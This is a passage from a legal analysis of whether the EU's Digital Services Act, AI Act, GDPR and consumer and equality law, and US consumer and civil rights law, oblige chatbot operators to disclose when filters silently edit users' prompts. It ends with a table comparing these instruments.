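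Contracts with developers mostly require a different kind of disclosure. Anthropic's usage policy requires consumer chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids developers to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems. If an operator knows its filter sometimes reverses the meaning of questions about medicines, that is arguably a known danger. But the user isn't a party to the agreement, so in practice only Meta could enforce it.

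### Could the Digital Services Act cover a prompt?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, store or help people find information. Article 14 requires them to explain in their terms, in plain language, any restrictions they place on information that users provide. The explanation must cover the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" they use for content moderation, including automated decisions. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to send a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts a particular item for breaking the law or the company's rules.

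Whether either duty applies to a chatbot depends first on what kind of service it is. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), two specialists in platform law, note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024. Article 14 is one of those duties, so it probably applies to ChatGPT's search function now.

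It is less certain that the designation covers the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine, and that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. But the Commission's reasoning on ChatGPT was quite broad. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, it relied on ChatGPT's ability to respond to users' questions, "including by searching the web". That description could also include questions ChatGPT answers without searching.

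It is also unclear whether editing a private prompt counts as content moderation. The argument that it does relies on the DSA's definition, which covers automated measures to detect and address user-provided information that breaks the company's terms. A prompt is information that a user provides, and a filter that deletes a word because a rule forbids it detects and addresses that information. Article 14 doesn't require the information to be public, and it applies even to companies that only transmit data.

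The argument against counting prompt editing as moderation is that the definition's examples, such as demotion and removal, affect whether other people can find or see something. Only the user sees a private prompt, and deleting a word from the model's copy doesn't restrict anyone's access to it. On this view, prompt editing is part of how the product computes an answer, like a search engine correcting a spelling mistake before looking for results.

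The broader reading of Article 14 seems stronger, at least when a filter enforces a published rule during a search. The article covers "any restrictions" on the use of the service in respect of users' information, and preventing a user from searching for gay bars is one. But it requires only a general explanation in the terms. OpenAI could comply by stating there that automated tools may remove words from queries, without telling users when that had happened.

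Article 17 would help users much more because it requires an individual notice. If it applied to the gay bars prompt, the operator would have to tell the user that it had removed the word, which rule it had relied on, whether software had made the decision and how to contest it. However, Article 17 covers only hosting services. ChatGPT saves conversations, which looks like hosting, but the saved conversation still shows the original prompt, so it is hard to argue that the edit removed or hid the stored item. An open refusal also leaves the stored prompt intact. A court could treat the edit or the refusal as a partial suspension of the service, which Article 17 also covers, but that would stretch a rule that seems aimed at longer-lasting restrictions.

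Many chatbots probably fall outside the DSA. For example, a bank whose assistant answers questions about mortgages is providing its own service, not storing or carrying information for its customers.

### What the designation adds

The heavier duties for very large services may reveal more about silent editing than Articles 14 and 17 do. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for ChatGPT to comply. From then on, OpenAI must assess its service's systemic risks, including those to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, taking its moderation systems into account. It must also act on the risks it finds and pay for independent audits.

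A filter that flagged harmless searches from some ethnic groups much more often than from others would clearly belong in that assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine also see a case for including the chat function as a "related system", even if the designation covers only search.

Under Article 40(4), outside researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. That could include samples of original prompts and their edited versions, which outside auditors have lacked. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study how Google's AI summaries affect publishers. Because prompts contain private details, OpenAI could object to sharing them or insist on strict safeguards. Article 40(12) provides a separate right to publicly accessible data, but that data wouldn't reveal edits made behind the interface.

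The Commission can fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. Users can complain to a national regulator and claim compensation for losses.

### The AI Act and the right to a copy

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to disclose deepfakes. The Act's transparency rules mostly concern matters other than changes to a user's input, so a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still answer a question the user didn't ask.

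One part of Article 50 comes closer by requiring companies whose systems generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. The Act exempts systems that don't substantially alter the input or its "semantics", so its drafters considered the difference between tidying someone's words and changing their meaning. A language model that rewrites prompts generates text, and a rewrite that changed the request wouldn't qualify for that exemption. But marking the edited prompt doesn't inform a user who never receives it. The answer would carry a mark whether or not the prompt was edited, because an AI wrote it.

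The Act's stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to assess applications, and a filter deletes "deaf" from an applicant's description of her needs. The provider has to tell the office about the system's known limitations, including, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The office has to tell the applicant that it is using the system, and she can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. These rules don't specifically require anyone to show her the edited text, but an explanation that left out the deletion would be hard to call meaningful.

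Those rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it a medical or legal question.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, may be more useful to someone who already suspects an edit. It gives people in the EU a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, usually within a month. The EU's Court of Justice interprets personal data broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it included a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. By the same reasoning, an edited prompt stored under a user's account would probably qualify, and the user could compare it with the original.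 This wouldn't help if the operator had deleted the edited version.

### Is silence a misleading omission?

EU consumer law applies to a chatbot regardless of how the company classifies it. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that an average consumer needs for an informed transactional decision, such as whether to buy or keep a product, and the omission is likely to change that decision.

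Whether a silent edit meets this test depends on the product and how often the edits matter. Someone who pays monthly for a research assistant would probably want to know that it deletes identity terms from questions, and might cancel on finding out. If a free chatbot once dropped "damn" from a question about a boiler, no reasonable consumer would have acted differently had they known. The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use an online service as a transactional decision, so the directive is easier to apply to free products. An operator couldn't necessarily protect itself with a vague sentence deep in its terms, because the directive also covers information a business hides or presents unclearly.

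A second directive, on digital content and services, requires a service to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A company can depart from that standard only if it specifically tells the customer how the service differs when the contract is made and the customer separately agrees. Most people would reasonably expect a chatbot to answer the question they typed. Subscribers whose questions were edited therefore have a fairly direct argument for remedies such as a price reduction, but they would have to prove that the edits had made the service worse.

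In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. The distinction matters for silent edits because the FTC decided in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about a hidden fire risk in tractors, that pure silence generally isn't deceptive. Omitting a fact is deceptive mainly when it makes something the company said misleading. An operator that advertised "answers to exactly what you ask" would therefore be open to a deception claim if it silently edited prompts, but one that promised nothing about how it handles prompts might not be.

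The FTC could still call the practice unfair, as it did with the tractors. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Silent editing fits the second condition well, because people can't avoid a change they don't know about. Substantial injury is harder to show. One person's wasted minute isn't substantial, but small losses across millions of users can be, and wrong medical advice might be enough by itself.

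The closest American precedent may be the FTC's case against AT&T, which sold "unlimited" mobile data plans but slowed service for heavy users. The FTC alleged that AT&T hadn't adequately disclosed this, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million. Customers still got a service, as users do after a silent edit, but it was worse than they had reason to expect. The comparison is limited because AT&T had made a specific promise and its customers could measure how much speed they lost.

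Only the FTC can enforce the federal act, but most states have similar laws that let consumers sue. An operator might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable. That defense applies more readily to deleting a slur than to failing to tell a paying customer about the deletion.

### Unequal effects on groups

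The EU's Race Equality Directive bans indirect discrimination in services offered to the public. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where people couldn't tamper with them, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage. Similarly, a white student might be able to object if a filter removed the word "Roma" from a question about Roma history.

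A claim about dialect would be harder to make. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court held that a person's country of birth alone doesn't establish their ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, including language, so dialect alone might not establish it either. A claimant would also need evidence about real users. Kim and colleagues measured false positive rates on machine-written prompts, so their results could justify an investigation but would be weak evidence of discrimination.

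If a claimant established a disadvantage, the operator would have to justify the filter. Preventing abuse is a legitimate aim, but the operator would struggle to prove that a silent edit was necessary when it could easily show users the change.

The operator also holds most of the evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice decided that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's file, but that a refusal to provide any information could count against the employer. A court might apply the same reasoning to an operator that refused to release any edited prompts.

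EU law prohibits discrimination in consumer services based on race, ethnic origin or sex, but not sexual orientation, religion or disability, which it protects mainly at work. A person whose chatbot deleted "gay" or "Muslim" from their question would therefore depend on national law, which varies by country.

US law makes unintended effects harder to challenge. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, bans racial discrimination in contracts, but the claimant has to prove intent. A word list might be easier to challenge than a classifier, because an operator deliberately puts "Black" on a list, while a classifier may learn to react to the word without anyone intending it. But deleting a word from everyone's prompts isn't the same as treating Black customers worse. Federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and courts have mostly declined to extend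 it to websites. California's Unruh Act applies to online businesses and bans discrimination based on sexual orientation, but it also generally requires proof of intent.

Employment is an exception because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets workers and job applicants challenge a neutral practice for its unequal effects. If an employer's screening chatbot misread answers in African American English because a filter had edited them, rejected applicants could sue without proving that anyone meant to exclude them. They would probably have to sue on their own, because a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

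### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach prompt edits? | What users or others must learn | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | The developer's own models, by its choice | Only if the model can detect the edit | That the model is declining or holding back, but not always why | The developer |
| DSA, Article 14 | Search engines, hosts and other intermediaries | Arguably, for ChatGPT's search function | General rules and tools, in the terms | National regulators and the Commission |
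| DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services | Probably not | The reasons for each restriction | National regulators and the Commission |
| DSA duties for very large services | ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Yes, if the edits create a systemic risk | Risk reports and audits for the public, data for vetted researchers | The Commission |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and users of AI systems | Hardly | That an AI is involved or made the content | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
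| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Indirectly | Known limitations, and the system's role in a decision | Mainly national authorities |
| GDPR right of access | Any company holding the personal data of people in the EU | Probably, if the company stores the edited prompt | A copy, on request | Data protection authorities and courts |
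| EU consumer law | Businesses selling to consumers | Yes, if the edits would affect a consumer's decision or make the service worse than expected | Material facts about the service | National authorities, consumer groups and courts |
| US consumer law | Most businesses | Possibly, as deception or an unfair practice | Facts that keep advertising from misleading; sometimes serious hidden risks | The FTC; under state laws, also states and consumers |
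| EU discrimination law | Providers of public services and goods | Yes, for unjustified racial, ethnic or sex-based disadvantage | Nothing automatically, but silence can count against the operator in court | Courts and, in some countries, equality bodies |
| US discrimination law | Depends on the statute | Mostly for intentional discrimination; unequal effects count in employment | Nothing until a lawsuit forces disclosure | Courts and government agencies |
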